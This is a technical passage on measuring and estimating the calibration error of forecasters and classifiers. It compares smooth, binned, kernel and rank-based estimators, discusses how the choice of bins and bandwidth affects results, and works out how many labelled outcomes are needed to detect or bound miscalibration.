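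The actual errors are much smaller, but noise still biases the estimate. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the running total is a random walk, and the sample Cutoff averages about 0.045 with 200 outcomes and 0.014 with 2,000, although the true value is 0. The sample maximum is too high on average for any set of weights, because it is the largest of many noisy averages. The direction of the bias is therefore known, unlike that of the binned ECE.

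Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, point out a related problem. For all the earlier measures they know of, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the sample value, so an uninformative forecaster tends to look better calibrated than one who reports the true probabilities. Their alternative cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a point, squares the total residual on each side, adds the two squares and divides by $n^2$. It then averages the result over all possible cuts. Noise raises this measure by the same amount for every forecaster judged on the same cases, so on average no forecaster scores better than one who reports the true probabilities.

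### How far is the nearest calibrated model?

Smooth calibration error may look like an arbitrary choice, but it is closely tied to a more intuitive quantity. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, define the distance from calibration as the average amount by which the predictions would have to change to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(X) - g(X)|.$$

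This is never more than the true calibration error, because replacing each prediction with its true frequency gives a calibrated model. It can be much less. The forecaster who says 0.60 and 0.65 would be calibrated if she said 0.625 every day, which would change each forecast by only 0.025.

Forecasts and outcomes alone don't determine this distance. If all we know about a day is which of the two forecasts it gets, the nearest calibrated forecaster is the one who always says 0.625. But if a barometer reading also revealed in advance whether it would rain, she could raise her forecast from 0.60 to 0.65 on wet days making up 5% of all days, and lower it from 0.65 to 0.60 on an equal number of dry days. It would then rain on exactly 60% of the days with a forecast of 0.60 and 65% of the days with a forecast of 0.65. This changes 10% of her forecasts by 0.05 each, so the distance is at most 0.005.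 An analyst who sees only forecasts and outcomes gets the same data in both cases.

Błasiok and colleagues use a pair of worlds like this to prove that no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can determine the distance to better than roughly its square. They therefore define a lower distance, the smallest distance compatible with the observed predictions and outcomes, and prove that the smooth calibration error is always between half and twice this lower distance. The true distance $d$ is at least the lower distance $\underline{d}$ and at most $4\sqrt{\underline{d}}$. A smooth error of 0.0025 means the lower distance is at most 0.005, but the true distance could still be as large as 0.28 under this bound.

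The lower distance from calibration can be estimated with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Rossellini and colleagues give this rate for the distance from calibration, but it is correct only for the lower distance. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that the true distance is harder to estimate, even for an analyst who sees all the information about each case. The number of outcomes needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct cases that could occur.

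The binned error also gives an upper bound: the distance from calibration is at most the binned error plus the width of the widest bin. If we replace every prediction in a bin with the frequency of the event there, the new model is calibrated, and no prediction has moved by more than the bin's gap plus its width. With ten equal-width bins, the bound is the binned error plus 0.1. It applies to the population's binned error, so estimating that error from a small sample adds uncertainty.

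This literature uses the word "consistent" in two senses. An estimator is consistent if it converges to its target as data accumulate. Błasiok and colleagues apply the word to the target itself, and call a calibration measure consistent if it is bounded above and below by powers of the distance from calibration, up to constant factors. Smooth calibration error and the kernel error with a Laplace kernel meet this definition, but the kernel error with a Gaussian kernel doesn't. The true calibration error doesn't either, although rankECE converges to its squared version in every fixed population.

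### Testable and actionable

Rossellini and colleagues say a measure of miscalibration should be testable and actionable. A measure is testable if a finite sample can reliably show whether its value is small, whatever the population. It is actionable if a small value guarantees good results for people who act on the predictions. Distance from calibration is not actionable, as an example in their paper shows.

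Suppose it rains on 75% of days, and a forecaster always says 0.75. She is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose she says 0.74 before every wet day and 0.76 before every dry one. Her forecasts have moved by 0.01, so her distance from calibration is at most 0.01. But it always rains after 0.74 and never after 0.76, so her true calibration error jumps from 0 to

$$0.75 \times 0.26 + 0.25 \times 0.76 = 0.385,$$

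and it stays above 3/8 however small the change.

A farmer covers his crops when the forecast is at least 0.75. Covering them on a dry day costs him 0.75, and leaving them uncovered on a wet day costs him 0.25, so 0.75 is the right threshold for a calibrated forecast. With the constant forecast, he covers them every day, at an average cost of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. With the altered forecasts, he covers them on every dry day and on no wet day. This doubles his average cost to 0.375, and a farmer who did the opposite would pay nothing.

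For decisions of this kind, Rossellini and colleagues prove that trusting the forecasts leads to a loss at most the true calibration error higher than that of the best possible rule based on the same forecasts. In the example, the extra loss is 0.375, close to the true calibration error of 0.385. Cutoff gives a weaker guarantee, because the extra loss is at most twice the Cutoff only in comparison with monotone rules, which never switch from acting to not acting as the forecast rises. The Cutoff in the example is 0.195, so it also responds to the altered forecasts.

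Restricting the comparison to smooth rules wouldn't make estimation possible. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that the loss relative to the best smooth adjustment of the forecasts can't be estimated from any finite sample, even though smooth weights make estimation easy. A smooth adjustment can cross a decision threshold any number of times by moving up and down a tiny amount, which is enough to reverse any pattern of decisions, whereas a tiny change in a smooth weight barely changes the average.

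Some guarantees are also possible for Cutoff that are not possible for the true calibration error. Given enough data, a procedure that estimates a trained model's Cutoff on fresh data, keeps the model if the estimate is low, and otherwise forecasts the overall frequency ensures a low Cutoff in every population. Isotonic regression, which recalibrates predictions by fitting a curve that never falls, also brings Cutoff towards zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in every population. Platt scaling can leave a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

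### Is the jump a defect?

Błasiok and colleagues consider it a flaw that an arbitrarily small change to the predictions can raise the true calibration error from 0 to almost 1/2. They also think the true calibration error greatly overstates the miscalibration of neural networks, which rarely give the same prediction twice. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* adds that changing a forecast from 60% to 59.999% shouldn't make the calibration error swing wildly, since machine learning practitioners usually treat the last digits of a prediction as insignificant.

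Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, reply that decisions are discontinuous. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% acts differently at 49.99% and 50.01%, so a measure of how much worse miscalibration makes her decisions must also jump. Rossellini and colleagues make the same point, and adapted the rain example from one Błasiok and colleagues had used to argue the opposite.

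Part of the disagreement is about which losses to count. Compared with the constant forecast, the altered forecasts harm only people whose threshold for acting lies between 0.74 and 0.76. Someone with a threshold of 0.5 acts every day with either set of forecasts, but the true calibration error also includes what she could have gained by noticing that it always rains after a forecast of 0.74. With two distinct forecasts, she could learn this within days. If the same information were spread over billions of distinct forecasts, no realistic sample would reveal it, and counting the missed gain as a loss seems less reasonable.

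People can also protect themselves by adding random noise to the forecasts before they act. Suppose the farmer adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each forecast. He now covers his crops on 45% of wet days and 55% of dry ones, and his average cost falls from 0.375 to 0.21, close to the 0.19 he would pay with the constant forecast. More noise hides the misleading digits better but also hides more of the useful ones. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with noise of size $\sigma$, the extra cost compared with a calibrated forecaster at distance $d$ is at most of order $\sigma + d/\sigma$, which is smallest when $\sigma = \sqrt{d}$.

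Hartline, Wu and Yang prove that no other treatment of the forecasts improves on this square root by more than a constant factor. Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small loss takes much more data. An estimation error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the smooth calibration error becomes one of order $n^{-1/4}$ in the bound on the loss, so, ignoring constants, 10,000 outcomes support a bound of about 0.1 rather than 0.01.

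### A 2026 measure that aims for both

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) proposes measuring miscalibration by how much it lowers decision-makers' payoffs. Its calibration decision loss is the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain, in hindsight, by replacing each action with another every time they took it. Economists call this gain swap regret. This loss lies between the square of the true calibration error and twice that error, so it is just as hard to estimate.

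*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no measure can avoid this problem if people act on the exact forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Every prediction in a sample is different, so someone who acts on the exact number could in hindsight replace each action with the one that suited the outcome. With a squared-error payoff, she would gain at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample. A measure that covers this missed gain, or regret, therefore can't approach zero on samples from a perfect forecaster.

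Their solution changes how people use the forecasts. A decision maker first rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of $1/m$, with probabilities that leave it unchanged on average, and then acts on the rounded value. For each decision threshold, the measure adds up how far the true frequencies of the rounded forecasts lie on the wrong side of the threshold, ignoring discrepancies smaller than $1/m$. The loss is the largest of these totals across all thresholds. The number of steps $m$ is the power of two that minimizes the larger of this loss and $1/m$. Bairaktari and colleagues call the result soft-binned calibration decision loss, or SCDL.

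For the forecaster who says 0.74 and 0.76, this procedure selects rounding to sixteenths and gives an SCDL of 1/16, or 0.0625. Rounding turns 84% of her forecasts into 0.75, and the farmer's average cost falls from 0.375 to 0.22. He could save another 0.06 by exchanging his actions in hindsight. The theorem guarantees that this saving is at most four times the SCDL, here 0.25, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. The guarantee isn't limited to monotone rules.

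Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the estimation error of SCDL is at most of order $(\ln n)^{3/2}/\sqrt{n}$, and that no measure with the same kind of guarantee can do better than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The best earlier option was to round the forecasts to about $n^{1/3}$ bins before acting and compute the binned ECE, which gives an error of order $n^{-1/3}$. These bounds don't show which method has the smaller error at ordinary sample sizes, because the factor $(\ln n)^{3/2}$ is about 28 with 10,000 outcomes. In their experiments, SCDL had the smallest variance in most settings. Unlike Cutoff, it also kept tracking swap regret when the best correction to the forecasts wasn't monotone.

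The guarantee covers only people who round before they act. A low SCDL doesn't protect a hospital that applies a fixed cutoff of 0.8 to a model's raw output. SCDL is also harder to explain than the true calibration error, because a value of 0.0625 limits regret but doesn't measure how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

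## How much does the result depend on the bins or the bandwidth?

The 20 rain forecasts had a binned ECE of 0.05 with one bin, 0.13 with three and 0.245 with four. A reported calibration error also depends on choices other than the number of bins.

| Choice | Usual options | Does it change the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities included | top label only, or every class | yes |
| Grouping by class | all classes together, or each class separately | yes |
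| Tiny predictions | keep them, or drop those below a threshold such as 0.01 | yes |
| Norm | absolute, squared, or the root of the squared error | yes |
| Type of bins | equal-width or equal-mass | no |
| Number of bins | usually 10 to 20 | no |
| Bandwidth (kernel estimators) | fixed by hand or by a rule | no |

Analysts who use different bins or bandwidths but the same norm and classes are estimating the same quantity, so any disagreement between them is estimation error. If they use different norms or classes, their answers should differ because they are measuring different things.

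### The ranking of methods can change too

Nixon and colleagues built 32 versions of the measure by combining two options for each of the first five choices in the table. They used each version to rank eight recalibration methods on one network trained on CIFAR-10. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one version. Temperature scaling came first under only four, all of which used equal-width bins, only the top label and pooled classes. These three settings are also the most common combination in the literature. Changing only the bins, from equal-width to equal-mass, moved temperature scaling from first place to fifth.

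In their ImageNet results, whether histogram binning appears to help or harm calibration can depend on how the error is measured. The method can pool all the classes or treat each class separately. Measured the usual way, the error fell from 0.067 to 0.015 with the pooled version but rose to 0.083 with the separate one. Measured class by class, it fell from 0.224 to 0.181 with the pooled version and to 0.156 with the separate one. Some of the large class-by-class values are probably noise, because splitting the images among 1,000 classes leaves few in each bin.

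Four of the five choices change the quantity being estimated, so not all of this disagreement is estimation error. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that their measures approximate different quantities. Some of the 32 versions are also duplicates. With ten classes, the top probability is never below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.01 removes nothing when only the top label counts. The rankings have no error bars, so chance may have decided some of the closer ones.

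Changing the number of bins is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the quantity being estimated. Nixon and colleagues compared the rankings of methods they got with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins gave more stable rankings, but even these depended a good deal on the number of bins. The study dates from 2019, so we can learn little about current models from its rankings, but binning still averages and adds noise in the same way.

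### Why do confident models cause trouble for equal-width bins?

Image classifiers tend to give their top label a probability close to 1. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* uses a beta distribution with parameters 2.8 and 0.05 as an example of such scores. With 15 equal-width bins from 0 to 1, about 93% of these scores fall in the top bin, which starts at 0.933.

This wastes the bins in two ways. First, the top bin combines predictions of 0.94, which imply an error rate of six in 100, with predictions of 0.999, which imply one in 1,000. If the model is underconfident at 0.94 and overconfident at 0.999, the two calibration errors partly cancel. Second, the lower bins are nearly empty, with about 14 cases in total in a sample of 200, and the observed frequency in a bin with a single case is always 0 or 1. For a perfectly calibrated model with these scores, those 14 cases produce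 most of the noise bias.

Equal-mass bins do almost the opposite. The lowest of 15 equal-mass bins stretches from 0 to about 0.93, and the other 14 divide the range above it. The bins are therefore narrow where most predictions fall, but forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 land in the same bin. Nixon and colleagues mention this drawback and note that using many more equal-mass bins would narrow the wide ones but add noise everywhere.

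An example from their appendix shows how much the type of bin can matter. A classifier makes 450 predictions of 0.52, all of them wrong, and 550 predictions of 0.58, all of them right. Ten equal-width bins put all 1,000 predictions into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean prediction is 0.553 and the frequency is 0.55, so the binned ECE is 0.003. With two equal-mass bins, the mean prediction is 0.526 and the frequency 0.10 in the lower bin, and the mean prediction is 0.58 and the frequency 1 in the upper bin. The binned ECE is then 0.423. If the pattern holds in the whole population, the true calibration error is 0.465.

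In simulations based on real image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found less bias with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins for every binned estimator tested. The advantage was smallest on ImageNet, where the scores were least skewed. If predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two types of bin are nearly the same.

### How many bins are best?

More bins mean more noise and less cancellation. For absolute error, the noise bias is at most of order $\sqrt{B/n}$ with $B$ bins and $n$ outcomes. If the calibration curve has a limited slope, the error hidden by cancellation is at most of order $1/B$. Futami and Fujisawa add the two together and look for the number of bins that makes the sum smallest. With constants $a$ and $c$, the sum is

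$$a\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}} + \frac{c}{B}.$$

At the minimum, adding a bin increases the first term as fast as it reduces the second:

$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{nB}} = \frac{c}{B^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad B = \left(\frac{2c}{a}\right)^{2/3} n^{1/3}.$$

The best number of bins therefore grows with the cube root of the sample size. At that number the sum equals $3c/B$, so the total error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as much data. Futami and Fujisawa obtain this rate for both equal-width and equal-mass bins. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2024) extends the cube-root rule to top-label calibration with any number of classes. The number of classes doesn't affect the rate, because only one probability per case goes into the bins.

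Another common choice is the square root of the sample size. This table compares the two rules with each rule's constant factor set to 1. The noise bias is the average binned ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Outcomes | Bins, cube-root rule | Noise bias | Bins, square-root rule | Noise bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 0.054 | 14 | 0.083 |
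| 1,000 | 10 | 0.031 | 32 | 0.056 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.016 | 89 | 0.033 |

In practice nobody knows the constant. In Futami and Fujisawa's bound, $a$ is about 1.18 and $c$ is $1 + L$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the calibration curve. With 1,000 outcomes, the formula gives 23 bins if $L$ is 1 and 47 if $L$ is 5. The bound's noise term is also too large for the forecaster in the table. With her actual noise bias and $L = 1$, the formula gives 55 bins.

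The formula can also give far too many bins, because it is based on the worst case for cancellation. Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the event happens half of the time whatever the model predicts. The true calibration error is 0.25. The calibration curve is flat and crosses the diagonal only at 0.5, so errors can cancel only in the bin containing 0.5. With an odd number of equal-width bins, the hidden error is $1/(4B^2)$. For five bins, that is 0.01, while the bound is 0.2. If a model's predictions are all too high, or all too low, no errors cancel and a single bin is best.

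Binning can benefit from a smoother calibration curve. For the flat curve, the hidden error shrinks as $1/B^2$. The hidden error is of order $1/B$ only when the curve zigzags across the diagonal in a large share of the bins. Futami and Fujisawa conclude that binning can't benefit from smoothness, because their bound stays at $1/B$ however smooth the curve is.

The best number of bins also depends on the estimator. For the debiased estimator of squared error, the remaining noise for a nearly calibrated model is of order $\sqrt{B}/n$. Balancing this noise against a hidden squared error of order $1/B^2$ gives $B$ proportional to $n^{2/5}$, or 36 bins for 8,000 outcomes if the constant is 1. Chatterjee and Barber found that the right choice also differs between real models, with ten bins giving good estimates for two pretrained sentiment classifiers and poor ones for two others.

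An analyst who only wants to detect miscalibration can use many more bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* derives the largest number of bins that still allows a reliable test, for forecasts of a continuous quantity rather than a yes-or-no event. With 5,000 outcomes and an error of 0.127 that oscillates 50 times, the limit is 303 bins if the test's two error rates may add up to 0.1, while the cube-root rule would give 17. By the paper's formula, 17 bins would retain about 2% of the error and 303 would retain about 96%. A test can work despite the extra noise because it subtracts the noise expected from a calibrated model. The analyst must still choose in advance how small an error the test should detect.

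### What do the automatic rules assume?

A kernel estimator replaces the number of bins with a bandwidth, which matters just as much. For example, the estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues compares each prediction with a weighted average of the other outcomes. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a tiny bandwidth makes the estimate far too high, because each average contains little more than one neighbouring outcome. A huge bandwidth brings every average close to the overall frequency of 0.5, so the estimate is about 0.25, the average distance between the predictions and 0.5. Binned ECE with a single bin would be close to zero for the same forecaster, because it averages the predictions as well as the outcomes.

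*Silverman's rule*, from a 1986 textbook by the statistician Bernard Silverman, sets the bandwidth of a bell-shaped kernel to

$$h = 1.06\, s\, n^{-1/5},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the predictions. With 200 evenly spread predictions it gives about 0.11. The rule is designed for estimating how densely the predictions are packed, and it is optimal for that when they follow a normal distribution. Confident classifiers are nothing like that. For the skewed scores described above, the rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.025 with 200 cases, even though two thirds of the scores lie within 0.0001 of 1. The few low scores determine the standard deviation, and so the bandwidth for all the rest. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* reports a similar failure for a kernel estimator whose bandwidth heuristic had worked on simpler synthetic data.

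*Leave-one-out likelihood* drops the normal distribution. For each candidate bandwidth, the analyst uses all the predictions except one to estimate the density at the missing one, and repeats this for every prediction. She keeps the bandwidth that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} k_h(p_i;p_j)\right).$$

If the rule did not leave out prediction $i$, it would always select the smallest bandwidth, because that puts a sharp spike on each prediction. Berta and colleagues use this rule for the kernel estimator in their tests, with 20 candidate bandwidths from 0.00001 to 1. The rule fails if every prediction has an exact copy, as happens when a forecaster rounds, because the copy then supplies the spike and the rule selects the smallest bandwidth anyway. This does no harm if she uses each probability hundreds of times, since the estimator then averages over identical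 forecasts, but if she uses each one only twice, every average consists of a single outcome.

A more serious weakness of both Silverman's rule and leave-one-out likelihood is that they don't use the outcomes. Two models with the same predictions get the same bandwidth, even if one has a straight calibration curve and the other has a curve that oscillates 50 times. The straight curve needs a wide bandwidth to reduce noise, while the oscillating curve needs a narrow one to avoid averaging out the oscillations.

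The *self-consistent bandwidth* does use the outcomes. It belongs to smooth ECE, a measure by Błasiok and Nakkiran that differs from the smooth calibration error of the previous section. As Berta and colleagues describe it, the analyst places each residual (outcome minus prediction) at its prediction, spreads it out with a bell curve of width $\sigma$, adds up the curves and averages the absolute height:

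$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\int_0^1\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t-p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)\Big|\,dt.$$

A wider curve lets more residuals of opposite sign cancel, so the result falls or stays the same as $\sigma$ grows. The analyst finds the value of $\sigma$ at which the result equals $\sigma$ and reports that value. An estimate of 0.04 means that an error of 0.04 remains after smoothing over a distance of 0.04.

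The rule needs no assumption about the calibration curve because it changes the target, treating differences between predictions as unimportant when they are small compared with the error itself. If a model always predicts 0.9 and the event happens 80% of the time, no errors cancel, and with unlimited data the value is 0.10, the true calibration error. The forecaster who says 0.60 and 0.65 when the true frequencies are 0.70 and 0.55 also has a true error of 0.10, but her value is only about 0.043, because smoothing mixes the two forecasts and their opposite errors partly cancel. Noise makes the estimate positive even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If the predictions are evenly spread, the smoothed noise is about $0.17/\sqrt{n\sigma}$. Setting this equal to $\sigma$, as the rule requires, gives the cube-root rate again, with an estimate of about $0.3\,n^{-1/3}$, or 0.05 with 200 outcomes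 and 0.015 with 8,000.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* proposes the *monotonic sweep*, an automatic rule for choosing the number of bins in binned ECE. The sweep starts with one bin and increases the number by one at a time, usually with equal-mass bins, until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next. It then uses the previous number of bins. Suppose 12 cases, sorted from lowest to highest prediction, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Two bins have frequencies of 2/6 and 4/6, three have 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, and four have 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. With five bins of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 cases, the frequency falls from 1/2 in the second bin to 1/3 in the third, so the sweep uses four.

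The sweep assumes that the true curve never falls and treats any fall as noise. The paper argues that this assumption should hold for a model trained by maximum likelihood with unlimited data. For a calibrated model with evenly spread predictions, the frequencies in neighbouring bins differ by $1/B$, and the noise in that difference is of order $\sqrt{B/n}$. The two become comparable when $B$ is roughly proportional to $n^{1/3}$, so the sweep approximately follows the cube-root rule, with a constant that depends on the data.

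But the sweep can be unreliable even when the curve never falls. For the model whose event happens half of the time whatever it predicts, the order of the first two frequencies is random, so in nearly half of all samples the sweep stops immediately and uses a single bin. With 200 outcomes, the estimate is then typically about 0.03, although the true calibration error is 0.25.

### Are estimators without bins free of settings?

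V-ECE has no bins, but the analyst has to choose a recalibration function and split the data into folds. The default function has many settings, which Berta and colleagues fixed in advance. Each fit uses at most 100 decision trees with a learning rate of 0.2 and stops after 20 rounds without improvement. The predictions for each of the five folds are an average over eight such fits.

A poor recalibration function lowers the average estimate, but the choice of function matters less for absolute error than for squared error. Berta and colleagues compared recalibration functions on real binary classifiers by how much error each recovered. For absolute error, all of them recovered similar amounts, even simple histogram binning. For squared error, the differences were larger, and the two binning methods recovered the least.

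On a small sample, the split into folds can affect the estimate more than the choice of recalibration function. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to 50 events, of which 43 happen, and the analyst uses the simplest recalibration function, the observed frequency in the other four folds. If the seven events that didn't happen are split 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 among the folds, V-ECE is 0.04. A different random seed could split them 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and V-ECE would be 0. Averaging the estimate over many random splits, before clipping at zero, removes most of the dependence on the split and keeps the guarantee that the average estimate never exceeds the true error.

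rankECE has no setting at all. Chatterjee and Barber describe it as a kind of binning with two cases in each bin, so in effect it fixes the resolution at the finest possible level. They prove that for any $K$ bins, the average of rankECE is at least the squared binned error in the population minus $4K/n$. This covers every choice of bins at once, so with enough data rankECE misses hardly any more error than the best bins would, and nobody has to find them. With 1,000 outcomes and ten bins, however, the allowance is 0.04, the squared error of a model that is off by 0.2 everywhere.

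### Reporting a range instead of one number

A simple remedy is to report how much the estimate changes with the settings. The analyst first fixes the target, including the norm and the treatment of classes, and then chooses a range of settings before looking at the results. She reports the lowest and highest estimates along with the main one. For binned ECE, a reasonable range covers both types of bins, with the number of bins running from half to four times the cube root of the sample size. For a kernel estimator she could halve and double the bandwidth, and for V-ECE she could change the folds and the recalibration function.

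Some papers already do part of this. *h-calibration* (2025), which proposes a recalibration method, evaluates top-label calibration with equal-width, equal-mass, debiased and sweep versions of the binned estimate, and reports two of them in more than one norm. Readers can therefore check whether one method beats another under every version. The results don't give a range for a single quantity, because estimates in different norms are of different quantities.

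For binned ECE, the range is hard to interpret without a baseline, because noise raises the estimate as the number of bins increases. The next table gives average estimates for 1,000 predictions spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, first for a calibrated model and then for one whose predictions are all too high by 0.05.

| Bins | Calibrated model | Model with a true error of 0.05 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
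| 5 | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 0.078 | 0.088 | 0.010 |

The baseline shows that noise explains the second model's whole rise from 0.05 to 0.09. Without the baseline, an analyst might suspect that wide bins were hiding some of the model's error. If cancellation within wide bins were hiding error, the estimate would climb faster than the baseline as the bins got narrower. Analysts can compute the baseline for their own models by drawing artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities, as described earlier for a single number of bins.

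The range of estimates across settings isn't a confidence interval, because every estimate uses the same outcomes and an unlucky sample can shift them all in the same direction. A narrow range can also be wrong because every setting misses the same error. For example, 5, 10 and 20 bins would all miss miscalibration that oscillated 100 times across predictions from 0 to 1.

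## How many labelled outcomes does a usable estimate need?

The number of labelled outcomes needed depends on what the estimate is for. Detecting that a model is miscalibrated takes the fewest outcomes. Putting a usefully narrow interval around the error takes more, and measuring the error closely takes more still.

Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and are all 0.1 too high, and an analyst uses the debiased estimator of squared error with ten bins. By the normal approximation, she needs about 470 outcomes to detect the miscalibration 90% of the time, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of calibrated models. To get a 95% interval for the size of the error, she needs about 1,500 outcomes for an interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.12, and about 8,800 for one from 0.09 to 0.11.

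### Detecting that a model is miscalibrated

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* includes a simulation of how often a test with a 5% false alarm rate misses miscalibration. The predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and events given probability $c$ happen with frequency $c^d$, so the model is calibrated when $d$ is 1. When $d$ is 1.45, events given a 50% chance happen 37% of the time, and the root-mean-square calibration error is 0.10.

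With fewer than 500 labelled outcomes, the test reliably detected only calibration errors above 0.10. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 outcomes. These limits applied to both the monotonic sweep and the usual binned estimate with equal-width bins, although the monotonic sweep missed fewer miscalibrated models.

Comparing the mean prediction with the overall frequency of the event, without bins, would have been a simpler and better test here. The curve $c^d$ lies entirely on one side of the diagonal, so the predictions are all too high or all too low. By the normal approximation, this test detects the error of 0.10 90% of the time with about 210 outcomes, and the error of 0.02 equally often with about 5,200. But it can miss a curve that crosses the diagonal, because opposite errors cancel.

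Finer bins can catch such a curve, and *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* gives a formula for how much data they need. It concerns forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each day we record the probability the forecaster had given to a temperature at or below the actual one. If she is calibrated, these numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, so each of $N$ equal bins should receive a share of $1/N$. Let $e$ be the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares and $1/N$. The signal-to-noise ratio of the best test is then approximately

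$$u = \frac{n e^2}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

This is the distance, in standard deviations, between the typical test results for a calibrated forecaster and one who is off by $e$. With the threshold halfway between them, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to $2\Phi(-u/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With 50 bins and an error of 0.1, the denominator is 10, so 2,000 outcomes give $u = 2$, and the two error rates add up to 0.32. With 4,000 outcomes, $u$ is 4 and the sum falls to 0.05. Still with 4,000 outcomes, either using 200 bins or having an error of 0.07 would bring $u$ back down to 2. The constants are different for yes-or-no outcomes, but the noise in the debiased estimator for a calibrated model depends on the numbers of bins and outcomes in the same way.

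### The smallest error that any test can detect

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) derives how the smallest detectable calibration error depends on the sample size $n$. Its test uses a debiased estimate of squared error. In the binary case, if the slope of the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal has a known upper bound, the test reliably detects errors above a constant times $n^{-2/5}$, using about $n^{2/5}$ bins. The paper proves that no test can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving the smallest detectable error therefore takes about 5.7 times as much data.

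Full multiclass calibration is much harder to test. With $K$ classes and the same limit on the slope, the smallest detectable error shrinks as $n^{-2/(K+3)}$, so halving it for ten classes takes about 90 times as much data. Lee and colleagues show that no finite sample guarantees detection if the curve is continuous but has no limit on how quickly it can change.

These rates don't give a sample size, because the constant depends on the slope limit and other unknown features of the model. The guarantee of detection also assumes that no region of predictions is nearly empty or extremely crowded, which is doubtful for a confident image classifier. The limit on false alarms requires neither this assumption nor a smooth curve.

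Because the smoothness of the curve is unknown, Lee and colleagues also offer an adaptive version of the test. It repeats the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and lowers the false alarm rate of each test so that the total stays at 5%. This raises the smallest detectable error only by a logarithmic factor. The thresholds from their theorem are too cautious in practice, so they recommend setting them by drawing artificial outcomes from the model's stated probabilities.

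Debiasing matters because the ordinary squared estimate can be lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. Suppose predictions are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75, with five cases in each bin. The ordinary estimate averages 0.0458 if the model is calibrated, but 0.0452 if every true frequency is 0.02 further from 0.5 than the prediction. Outcomes vary less when their probability is further from 0.5, and in this example that reduces the noise bias by more than the miscalibration adds. Lee and colleagues prove that this can also happen in large samples with the number of bins that is best for their debiased test.

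A model with a lower binned ECE can still fail a calibration test that a model with a higher one passes. On CIFAR-10, after recalibration by isotonic regression, a ResNet-50 network had a binned ECE of 0.62% and a VGG-19 network had 1.13%. Lee and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the network was calibrated for ResNet-50 but not for VGG-19.

Passing a calibration test doesn't show that a model is calibrated, since the sample may be too small to reveal the error. Failing one may not matter much, because no model trained on finite data is likely to be perfectly calibrated, and with enough outcomes nearly every model would fail. Users usually need to know how large the error could be.

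### Putting an interval around the error

A confidence interval requires an estimate of how much the result would vary between samples. For the debiased estimator, this depends on the unknown error itself. Suppose every prediction is off by $\delta$, and let $v$ be the variance of a single outcome. With $B$ equal-mass bins, the measured gap in each bin is $\delta$ plus noise of variance $s^2 = Bv/n$. The square of that gap has variance $4\delta^2 s^2 + 2s^4$. Averaging over the bins divides this by $B$, so

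$$\text{variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{4\delta^2 v}{n} + \frac{2Bv^2}{n^2}.$$

If the model is calibrated, the first term is zero and the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Otherwise, the first term eventually dominates and the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The analyst doesn't know which case applies, and an interval designed for one can be wrong in the other.

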